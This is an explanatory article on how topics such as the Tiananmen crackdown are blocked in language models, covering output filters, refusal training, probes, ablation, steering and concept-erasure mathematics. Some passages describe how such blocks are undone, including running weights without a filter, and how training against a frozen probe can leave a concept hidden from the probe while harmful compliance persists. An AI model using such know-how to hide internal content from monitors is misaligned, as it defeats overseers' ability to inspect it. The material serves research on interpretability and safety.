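# Blocking Topics in Language Models: Output Censorship and Internal Representations

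## What it means to block a topic, and where in the system it can be done

Blocking a topic in a language model means keeping the model, or the service built around it, from discussing that topic with users. Developers block instructions for making weapons, for instance, and Chinese regulations require companies to block politically sensitive content. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and information about whatever that text covers tends to be in the model before anyone decides to block it. Some blocks leave that information in place and control only what reaches the user, while others change the model itself.

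Early users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, found the topic blocked when they asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which the Chinese government put down with military force. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) record that the chatbot said it was not sure how to approach this type of question yet and offered to talk about maths, coding and logic problems instead. Taken literally, this is a claim about the chatbot's ability, but the wording doesn't show whether it is true. A model that contained no information about the crackdown could give the same reply as one that contained a full account of it. Telling them apart requires tracing how the model processes the question internally.

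### From the question to the answer

The model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list that the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long.

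*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how each layer adds to the hidden state and passes the sum on. One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "Square" can pick up "Tiananmen" and the one for "protests" can pick up both. The other comes from the MLP, a block that works on one token at a time and often supplies remembered facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. When the model refuses a request, it generates the refusal the same way, starting with a token such as "Sorry".

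A representation is the pattern in the hidden states that carries information about something. The Tiananmen question may produce one representation of the event and another of its political sensitivity. Representations don't have to match the wording of the text. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the writer Yascha Mounk that when a typical model translates the Spanish "gato" into the Portuguese "gato", the hidden states about halfway through the model decode to the English "cat" or "feline".

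Researchers often treat a model's representation of a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. How far a hidden state lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A feature is a single concept or property, such as "politically sensitive", that the model represents, often as such a direction. Barez and colleagues consider this linear picture a useful approximation with known exceptions, and they warn that an identified direction may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

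### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's hidden states without changing the model. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave models 24 politically sensitive prompts, some about Tiananmen, and 24 matched controls. Frank then trained a probe to separate the two groups using the hidden state of each prompt's last token. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that hidden state and classifies the prompt as sensitive if the sum is above a threshold.

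A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need the labelled examples that probes require for every concept. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each hidden state using only a few of them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and may find one that responds to Tiananmen. *Math for AI safety* (2026) leaves open whether the model really uses these features or whether they are only a convenient way to describe its hidden states.

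Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. Steering adds to a direction or feature, or fixes its strength, while the model runs. For example, if a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, it might be (3, 4). If the direction for political sensitivity is (1, 0), the reading along it is 3. Ablation changes the state to (0, 4). Steering the original state by +5 gives (8, 4), and the model then computes as if the question were far more sensitive than it is.

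Frank writes ablation as h′ = h − α(h·v)v, where h is the hidden state, v is the direction (scaled to length one) and α is the strength. At α = 1, the component along v disappears. Above 1, its sign flips. For example, if v = (1, 0), α = 2 turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). Frank's tests on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20, so the "ablation" in those tests reversed the component rather than just removing it.

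Concept erasure is more demanding because it must transform hidden states so that no classifier in a given class, such as linear classifiers, can still detect the concept.

All these edits run into entanglement, which means that the representations of two things overlap, so changing one also changes the other. Suppose the same toy model represents street protest in general along (0.6, 0.8). The ablation lowers that reading from 5 to 3.2, even though street protest in general was not its target. Barez and colleagues describe a widely held hypothesis, superposition, that models represent more features than a hidden state has numbers. In that case, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap.

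### Where the block can go

| Place | What the developer does | What becomes of the Tiananmen question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes documents about the event before training | The model has little or nothing to recall, unless a search tool supplies the facts later |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Trains the finished model further to remove the knowledge, which is called unlearning, or rewrites the particular weights that seem to store it | The layers that used to supply the facts should no longer do so |
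| Hidden states at run time | Ablates or steers a direction during each computation | The weights still hold the facts, but the altered hidden states change what the model does with them |
| The model's choice to decline | Trains the model on examples of refusal, or puts an instruction ahead of every conversation | The model processes the question and writes a refusal |
| A filter around the model | Runs a separate check on the question, the answer or both | The model may never receive the question, or may write a full answer that the user never sees |

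Training a model to decline to answer changes its weights, as unlearning does, but it targets the answer, whereas unlearning targets the knowledge behind it. Unlearning can still fail to remove that knowledge and suppress only the answer.

Commercial services combine these blocks. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes Chinese developers who fine-tune their models towards "core socialist values" and then add a keyword filter, which forces the user to restart the conversation when either the user or the model uses a banned term. Users can't easily tell these layers apart, but one way to separate them is to run the same weights somewhere else. The Takshashila Institution's *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that a completed answer about Tiananmen vanished, leaving a blank screen, while the same model on third-party servers answered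 without censorship. This suggests a filter was responsible, at least for the topics compared. The finding does not generalise to every Chinese model, because Frank got propaganda and evasion from models he had downloaded and run himself.

Where a block is placed also determines how easily someone can undo it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The refusal behavior learned in training is part of the weights, but Barez and colleagues note that later training on unrelated tasks can accidentally weaken it.

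### Two questions

A filter on the output leaves the model's internal representations intact, because it handles only text and never touches a hidden state. Whether refusal training also leaves them intact has to be tested by experiment, because the training changes weights throughout the model and could in principle degrade or erase the model's representation of 1989. Frank uses "detection" to mean that the hidden states encode a concept, and "routing" to mean that a learned process turns the detected concept into a policy such as answering, refusing or reframing. A block could change routing without changing detection.

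The other question is whether intervening on the representation leaves the rest of the model intact. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. Refusal training might leave the representation of the protests whole, but that representation may still overlap with the model's representations of Chinese history, or of demonstrations in general, and removing it would then remove part of those too. Or training might scramble what the model knows about the protests, while shifting its activations slightly along a refusal direction at run time changes very little except whether the model declines.

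"Intact" can also mean that a network contains a concept or, more strongly, that it uses the concept. Bau distinguishes the two, and a probe can show only the first. A concept can remain in the hidden states even if no later layer uses it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change it and observe the output, and that edit can have side effects. Evidence that a concept is intact in the stronger sense therefore depends partly on how well researchers can change the concept without side effects.

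### Reading, editing, and training against a probe

People confuse these three activities partly because all of them use probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that developers now use probe-like techniques for control as well as diagnosis, either intervening on directions at run time or penalising them during training.

Reading a model's hidden state with a probe cannot damage the model. The probe computes a number from a copy of the hidden state, and the original passes to the next layer unchanged, so the model produces the same tokens with or without the probe. A service that uses the probe to decide which answers to block can block the wrong ones. Those errors are in the service rather than the model, and they stop when the probe is disconnected.

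Editing internals means changing hidden states or weights so that a concept becomes weaker, disappears or is forced to be active. Every later layer then computes from the altered values, so damage can spread. An edit to hidden states lasts only while it is being applied, whereas an edit to the weights stays until someone restores the old ones.

Training against a probe adds the probe's reading to the score that training tries to improve. If the probe detects the forbidden concept, training adjusts the weights until it no longer does. This can remove the concept from the model, or leave it encoded in a form that this particular probe can't detect. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* reported this problem in 2018. The classifier used during training ended at 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a fresh one of the same design still reached 56.0%. The paper also cautions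 that removing the attribute may remove information the model needs for its main task.

The effect of training a model against a probe depends heavily on whether the probe stays fixed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when the probe was frozen, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Behaviour did improve when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. If a probe no longer detects a concept after the model has been trained against it, that is weak evidence that the concept is gone, so researchers usually fit a new probe to check.

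### What counts as breaking the model

Damage here means that the model does worse than the same model without the block on things the block was not supposed to affect. A model with Tiananmen removed should do worse on questions about Tiananmen, so the useful test questions are those about unrelated topics and similar ones. Frank, for example, pairs Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guardsmen shot students in 1970.

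Benchmark accuracy is the most common measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, such as MMLU, which covers broad factual knowledge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method lowered a model's MMLU score by 16 points and another kept it within about 3 points of the original, so the loss depends heavily on how the edit is done.

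Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to reach Tiananmen Square by underground. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

False facts are harder to count than refusals because someone has to know the right answer. Frank sorted answers after ablation into eight categories, including wrong event, wrong date, garbled text, refusal and accurate answer. A test that only looks for refusals would miss a fluent answer that describes the wrong massacre.

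Researchers usually measure the last of the four, incoherent text, by having another model score how coherent an answer is and whether it stays on the subject. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 under steering, against about 88 when the researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found losses of coherence that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict, so a stable benchmark result does not by itself show that an edit is harmless.

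Frank's human and AI raters agreed only 54 to 57% of the time on a sorting task with eight categories, which weakens the scores that depend on a judge. He considers automated judges adequate for coarse distinctions, such as whether an answer is invented, but unreliable for finer ones.

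## Why removing a concept can remove other information: the mathematics

At a strength of 1, Frank's ablation formula becomes h′ = h − (h·v)v. This removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If v points partly at the topic and partly at something the model uses for other tasks, ablation removes some of both.

In a simple example, a hidden state has two numbers. The first measures the blocked topic, the Tiananmen crackdown, and the second measures street protest in general. A text about a strike in France has the hidden state (0, 1). For simplicity, a text about the crackdown has (1, 0). Removing a clean probe direction, v = (1, 0), leaves the strike text unchanged because its reading is 0, and moves the crackdown text to (0, 0).

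Now suppose the probe finds the slanted direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The strike text has a reading of 0.6 along v, so ablation subtracts 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36) and leaves (−0.48, 0.64). The text loses 36% of its protest reading, although it had nothing to do with the topic. The crackdown text has a reading of 0.8 along v and ends at (0.36, −0.48), so it keeps 36% of its topic reading.

A new probe could still tell the two texts apart because their edited states lie at different points along the direction (−0.6, 0.8), with the strike text at 0.8 and the crackdown text at −0.6. Ablating that direction too would hide the topic, but it would also move both states to (0, 0), which would erase all the information they held.

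Ablation removes the component along v completely only when its strength α is 1. At any other strength, it leaves 1 − α times the component, and a new probe can recover the original by rescaling what is left. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) checked this in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, using a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. They fitted new probes for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in three models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The probes averaged 89.3% accuracy both before and after the filter. A new probe could likewise still have found the topic after Frank's edits. At his highest strength, 20, a reading of 3 becomes −57. The later layers may never have received such a value in training, which is one possible reason for the confabulated answers he got from Qwen3-8B.

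### Why probes come out slanted

Better data or more careful training may not stop a probe from slanting. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that probes can slant even in conditions chosen to favour a clean one. They assume that the hidden state splits into features that the concept causes and features that some other task needs. They also assume that a linear rule using only the concept's features classifies every training example correctly, so the probe gains no accuracy by using the others. The slant comes from a third assumption, that the other task's features also correlate with the concept label among the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary.

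The proof concerns max-margin training, which picks the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Ordinary training with logistic loss approaches the same boundary on separable data if it runs long enough.

An example with four texts shows the effect. Both numbers in a hidden state are measured from their averages, so they can be negative. Two texts on the topic have hidden states (1, 0.75) and (3, −1), and two other texts have (−1, −0.75) and (−3, 1). The clean probe (1, 0) gives readings of 1, 3, −1 and −3, so it classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. The slanted probe (0.8, 0.6) gives 1.25, 1.8, −1.25 and −1.8, so it also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.25. Training therefore selects it over the clean probe. No direction gives a larger margin, because the reading for (1, 0.75) cannot exceed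 that vector's length, which is 1.25.

The average protest reading in this example is slightly lower in the topic texts (−0.125) than in the others (0.125). The probe still slants towards protest because the two borderline texts determine where the boundary goes. A researcher who checked only the correlation between protest and the topic across the whole dataset would miss this.

The paper's general proof, Lemma 3.1, works the same way. Kumar and colleagues start with the clean probe and tilt it slightly towards the other task's features. The borderline examples move away from the boundary, and if the tilt is small enough, the remaining examples stay far enough from it. When the concept occupies a single dimension, the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

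Matched controls, such as Frank's pairing of Tiananmen with Kent State, should reduce the slant for properties the two texts share. Both are about soldiers and student protesters, so those features do little to help a probe tell the texts apart. The pairing does not reduce the slant for properties that differ, such as the country.

### Repeated projection and adversarial training

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, ablates its direction, trains a new probe on the result and repeats until no linear probe can find the concept. Kumar and colleagues show in Theorem 3.2 that if the probes are slanted, the first projection mixes the concept's features with the useful ones, and later projections cannot separate them again. In an extreme case, the probe relies only on the useful features, so the projection damages them and leaves the concept intact. Each further step shortens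 the hidden states as long as the new probe finds a direction that the earlier ones did not cover. After enough of these steps nothing remains, as happened after two steps with the strike and crackdown texts.

The theorem assumes a fixed representation and max-margin probes, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those restrictions. They used four datasets, each with a main task and a concept to remove:

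| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | The author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The experiments began with a main-task classifier that didn't use the concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. On the synthetic text, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, and did so faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. On MultiNLI, the classifier ended at chance for every nonzero level of correlation. On the two Twitter datasets, its accuracy fell below 60%.

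Kumar and colleagues kept the main-task classifier fixed in these runs, so it could not adapt to the altered hidden states. That makes the result more relevant to blocking a topic at run time, when a language model's later layers are also fixed. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic run, when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the input shifted its predictions by about 25%, more than before the removal began.

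These failures also affect amnesic probing, which removes a concept and takes any loss of performance as evidence that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers performed worse after the removal even though they had never used the concept. A loss of performance after removing a topic is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on it, unless the researcher can rule out that the edit removed something else.

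Adversarial removal, the kind of training against a probe that left demographic attributes recoverable in the 2018 study, trains the main classifier and the concept probe together. Theorem 3.3 shows that, under similar assumptions, a representation can still contain the concept even though the probe scores exactly as it would on one without the concept, and the main task has a wider margin on it. With a further condition on the borderline examples, this representation also does better on the combined training objective, so training can end up with it. In the paper's example, the task is to predict people's professions while hiding their gender. The gender probe scores 50% and the profession classifier 100% on both of two representations, but the one that uses gender has the wider margin.

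Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the other real datasets. On the synthetic text, it introduced a reliance on sentence length that was absent after ordinary training. In MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy levelled off higher when the concept and task were more strongly correlated. A probe can reach that accuracy using only the task's features, so its accuracy cannot show whether the concept's own features are gone.

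Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways, but prove it only for these two. Their experiments used classifiers built on smaller language models and word embeddings, and none generated text.

### Erasing a concept by making averages equal

A method can avoid slanted probes by not training a probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Here, "cannot detect" means that for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss common in training, no linear predictor does better than one that always gives the same answer.

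A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average hidden state. With a convex loss, replacing the varied outputs with their average cannot raise the average loss. So the predictor does at least as well if each text's hidden state is replaced by its class average, and if those averages coincide, it cannot distinguish the classes. Conversely, if two averages differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly along the difference lowers its loss.

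The proof does not cover non-linear detection. Suppose that half the texts on a topic have a reading of −2, the other half have a reading of 2, and all other texts have a reading of 0. Both groups average 0, so the topic is linearly undetectable by the theorem, but squaring the reading always identifies the topic because it gives 4 for texts on the topic and 0 for the rest.

To make the averages equal with as little change as possible, Belrose and colleagues derive

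r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where x is the hidden state, E[X] is the overall average and r(x) is the edited state. W rescales the hidden states so that every direction varies equally and independently. P keeps the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept this reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. LEACE measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ but makes the correction along δ. Ordinary ablation uses one direction for both jobs, so it has less freedom to spare other features. Applied to the four texts from the slanted-probe example, the two methods give very different results:

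| Text | Original | After ablating the slanted probe | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, borderline | (1, 0.75) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.875) |
| Topic, clear | (3, −1) | (1.56, −2.08) | (1, −0.875) |
| Other, borderline | (−1, −0.75) | (0, 0) | (1, −0.875) |
| Other, clear | (−3, 1) | (−1.56, 2.08) | (−1, 0.875) |

After LEACE, the two topic texts occupy the same two points as the other two texts, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate the groups. LEACE changes the protest readings by only 0.125, whereas ablation with the slanted probe removes the protest reading from the borderline texts and more than doubles it in the clear ones. This example is unusually favorable to LEACE because the average protest reading hardly differs between the groups.

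When a useful feature does differ on average between text about the topic and other text, LEACE has to remove the difference. Belrose and colleagues did not test this on topics, so its consequence for blocked topics is an inference from the theorem. Text about the Tiananmen crackdown has more to do with China, students, soldiers and 1989 than most text does. If the model represents each of these as a direction, LEACE must make the average value along each direction the same in both groups, because a linear classifier could use any remaining difference to detect the topic. The features still vary within each group, but Tiananmen text no longer registers as more Chinese or more political than other text on average.

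The choice of comparison texts therefore affects what the model loses. If the comparison texts are cooking recipes, erasure has to equalise information about politics, violence and dates. With accounts of other massacres instead, it can leave most of that information alone and would mainly equalise what is specific to China and to 1989.

Removing a concept can remove little other information. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the hidden states that BERT, an early language model, produced for a set of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

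Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, worsened the models' predictions much more. Belrose and colleagues erased them at every layer of several models, working from the first layer onward and fitting each edit to the hidden states that the earlier edits had produced. They call this concept scrubbing. They then measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. As controls, they removed the same number of random directions and also scored a predictor that uses only token frequencies. SAL is an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

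| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

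Three of the four Pythia models performed worse than the predictor that ignores context. Removing random directions did little harm, so the damage came from what the edit removed. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech and attribute SAL's extra losses to damage to other useful features. Some of LEACE's losses may have the same cause, since it must also equalise anything that differs on average between nouns and verbs.

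Every word has a part of speech, but very little text concerns any one political event, so these figures are weak evidence of how much damage erasing a topic would do. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

The number of dimensions removed also matters. In a separate BERT experiment, INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, but a classifier could still detect parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. According to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP at several layers damages a model so much that its output becomes gibberish.

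### Superposition and interference

Even a perfectly accurate direction may overlap with others, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, some overlap is unavoidable. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a great many features can fit with little overlap. But learned features are not random, and related ones may well overlap more.

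Suppose the topic direction and the protest direction have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and a text contains one unit of protest and nothing else. Its reading along the topic direction is 0.2. Ablating the topic removes that part, which leaves the protest component at √(1 − 0.04), or 98% of its original length. Steering the topic up by 10 units instead adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the protest reading, which triples it from 1 to 3.

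Steering, which forces a feature on, can therefore do more harm than ablation, which removes it. The difference is greatest on harmless text, which a block should leave alone. Ablation subtracts only as much of the feature as a text already has, and harmless text has little. Steering adds the same 10 units to every text, including a recipe. Ablation also makes large changes on text that is strongly about the topic, where the developer wants a change.

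Ablating more directions does more damage to other concepts. If ten directions at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.2 with protest, ablating all ten leaves protest at √(1 − 0.4), or 77% of its length. Ablating twenty leaves 45%, and ablating twenty-five leaves nothing. Removing one direction is often not enough to erase a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that if a model encodes a concept non-linearly, a linear projection may have to remove extra dimensions that also contain other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace. Beyond a certain point in its tests, removing more dimensions hardly improved the erasure and significantly reduced the usefulness of the remaining representation.

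These calculations cover only one layer, and later layers may correct a small disturbance or amplify it. Razdan and Balamurugan compared pairs of responses from a model under the same steering, with and without the matrix in their filter. The matrix moved the hidden states only 0.1% to 8% as much as the rest of the intervention did. Even so, the wording differed in 285 of the 480 pairs, although the targeted trait showed no consistent change on average. A small change in the hidden states can alter one token, and every later token then depends on the new one.

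*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that researchers often steer one concept at a time. This leaves open how often other concepts change too. Even when researchers find separate features for two concepts, changing one concept may also change the other. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf propose constraining features to be almost at right angles to each other, so that changing one disturbs the others less.

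*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) instead keeps each erasure step within the region that the hidden states of natural text occupy, which it estimates from ordinary inputs. Avitan assumes this region is a small, structured part of the space. In the opening example, slanted ablation gave the strike text a topic reading of −0.48. If no ordinary text has a negative reading there, the edit moved the hidden state outside the region. Avitan reports a better balance between hiding the concept and preserving other information than similar edits achieve without the restriction.

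### Limits on any erasure method

Slanted probes and too many projections are faults of particular methods. Information theory gives a limit that no method can pass. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures usefulness as I(Z;X), the number of bits that the edited hidden state Z carries about the original X. Erasure of a concept A is perfect when Z carries no information about it, or I(Z;A) = 0. Since the edit uses only X, the information splits as

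I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The rest is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty remaining about the hidden state once the concept's value is known.

For example, suppose a model has eight equally likely hidden states, four for text on the topic and four for other text. Identifying the state takes three bits. Once we know whether the text is on the topic, four possibilities remain, and distinguishing them takes two bits, so an edit that erases the topic perfectly can keep at most two bits about the state. An edit that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about the topic. The paper's upper bound guarantees that some edit can keep 2.5 bits while leaking at most about 0.83 bits.

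Under this bound, removing a yes-or-no topic never requires losing more than one bit, but the bound doesn't measure whether the later layers can use the bits that remain. An edit can keep the full two bits by merging each topic state with its own non-topic state. There are 24 ways to pair them, and all keep the same number of bits. One pairing might merge an account of the crackdown with an account of a different protest, which the later layers could handle sensibly, but another might merge it with a recipe.

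*MUtE* (2026) deals with this choice by linking erasure to counterfactuals, such as the hidden state the same text would have if it were not about the topic. Its argument assumes an oracle predictor. The information bound also assumes that the number of possible hidden states is finite and that topic and non-topic text never share one. The paper cautions that its limits may not be achievable for every concept and dataset.

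In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe when a concept can be erased without losing other information. They treat the hidden state as a function, possibly non-linear, of the concept and all the other information. If the other information is statistically independent of the concept, and different combinations of the two always produce different hidden states, an ideal erasure can keep all of the other information. If the two are dependent, some of the other information reveals the concept, so no edit can keep all of it and still hide the concept. In their simulation, a small dependence caused a correspondingly small loss.

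A political topic is unlikely to be independent of everything else, because text about Chinese history is far more likely to mention Tiananmen than text about football. How much other information is lost with the topic depends on how strong this dependence is, and these theorems do not measure that for any real topic. The method is also hard to use inside a language model, because Simai and colleagues' erased state is a new encoding that the model's later layers were not trained to read. To continue the computation, a developer would have to decode it back into an ordinary hidden state with a chosen value for the concept, such as "not about Tiananmen".

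*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that image generators face a related trade-off between making an erasure hard to undo and preserving other concepts. A lower bound on this trade-off depends on the overlap coefficient, which is the fraction of the target concept's activation region that other concepts share. The proof concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, so it does not automatically apply to language models.

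*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) states that developers can erase harmful concepts from language models without degrading benign abilities in linear settings, but not in the general non-linear setting. Both parts of this claim need qualification. Linear erasure also does some damage when a benign ability depends on a feature that is more common in harmful text, because LEACE's condition forces the feature's average to be the same in harmful and benign text. The linear result must therefore assume that the useful features do not predict the harmful concept.

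The defensible reading of the non-linear result is that no method succeeds for every possible non-linear encoding. Erasure can still work for some encodings. Suppose one part of the hidden state is independent of the harmful concept and the other part encodes only that concept, however complicated the encoding. Discarding the second part erases the concept and loses no other information. The result doesn't establish whether a particular language model encodes a particular topic in a way that is difficult to erase.

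Yang and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model so that harmful concepts are easier to erase. They rewrite the training examples so that each answer first identifies any unsafe concept in the request and then decides how to respond. This is meant to let a linear edit remove the harmful concept. They report that the treated models resisted far more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and still did well at mathematics and coding. The lay summary of the conference version describes the effect as untangling unsafe concepts from benign ones. Because the method requires retraining, a developer cannot apply it to a finished model at run time.

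### How far the theorems reach into large models

The theorems describe distributions, but a developer has only a sample of texts. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE on 120 examples, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested it on a further 40. The probe's average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.3%, still well above chance (50%). INLP with 20 directions gave a similar 66.9%. Removing equal numbers of random directions left accuracy at about 89%. With thousands of dimensions and only 120 examples, the estimated class averages differ from the true ones, which probably explains at least part of the new probe's above-chance accuracy.

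Guarding against non-linear classifiers is even harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can do this without damage unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, they note, the hidden states could encode the concept as a cipher would, so finding it would amount to breaking the cipher. Nobody has shown that language models encode concepts this way.

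Some evidence also suggests that the problem eases as models improve. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) compared erasure across several language models and found that the more capable ones separated concepts better and lost less usefulness for the same degree of protection. But the comparison treated the hidden states as data for other classifiers. Razdan and Balamurugan also tested erasure only on hidden states and generated no text afterwards, so neither result shows whether a model could still write a sound answer about Kent State after Tiananmen was erased.

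## What probes find inside models that have been told or trained not to say something

An instruction or further training can change a model's hidden states, which an output filter cannot do. An instruction such as "do not mention X" changes them because it is part of the model's input, and training changes them by adjusting the weights. Researchers can use probes to test whether the model still represents the topic in either case.

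### Instructions not to mention a concept

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested such instructions on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to a 1987 psychology finding that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent.

The test covers 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm, politics and fraud. It uses 136 prompts that invite an answer close to one of them, each in five versions. All five versions of the white bear prompt begin "Describe an arctic environment."

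| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly suppressed | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated | "Do not mention flowers." |

Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer, using examples that expressed the concept and matched examples that did not, including near misses such as a text about a large animal moving through snow. They scored the probes on held-out prompts, which matters because a probe fitted to a small sample can separate even randomly assigned labels. The average AUC was between 0.86 and 0.92. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

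The result depends on which tokens' hidden states the probe reads. The table gives the probes' average readings, from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (present), at the layer where suppressed and absent prompts differed most. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Hidden states read | Layer | Absent | Indirectly suppressed | Suppressed | Mentioned | Suppressed minus absent | Cohen's d |
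|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens tied to the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 2.66 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.632 | 2.11 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.389 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.278 | 0.72 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati summarise their results as mentioned > suppressed ≫ absent. The layers in the table don't follow that order, since the suppressed reading is the highest in every row, but deeper layers do. From layer 8 onwards, readings on the concept's own tokens are 0.02 to 0.07 higher for mentioned prompts than for suppressed ones, which forbid the concept, and about 0.6 higher for suppressed prompts than for absent ones, which leave it out.

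In the last-token row, asking for a white bear unexpectedly gives a lower reading than asking the model not to mention one. This may be due to the wording. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, whereas the request to include it ends with "in the description", and by layer 3 the last token may not contain much information from earlier words. In deeper layers, the last-token reading falls under suppression but stays high when the prompt asks for the concept. The instruction therefore seems to weaken the concept at the token from which the model computes its next word, though the concept remains easy to find elsewhere in the prompt.

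### Does the probe only detect the words of the instruction?

A probe may find white bears in "Do not mention white bear" simply because the words are there. The readings at layer 0 support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and the study reports 33 sets of readings, so layer 0 should be the list of numbers that each token receives before the first layer runs. At that stage, the numbers for "bear" are the same whatever the rest of the sentence is. On the concept's tokens, suppressed and mentioned prompts both read 0.802 at layer 0, which is 0.583 above absent prompts. The gap between suppressed and absent prompts grows in later layers but returns to 0.588 at the last layer, about what the words alone produced at layer 0.

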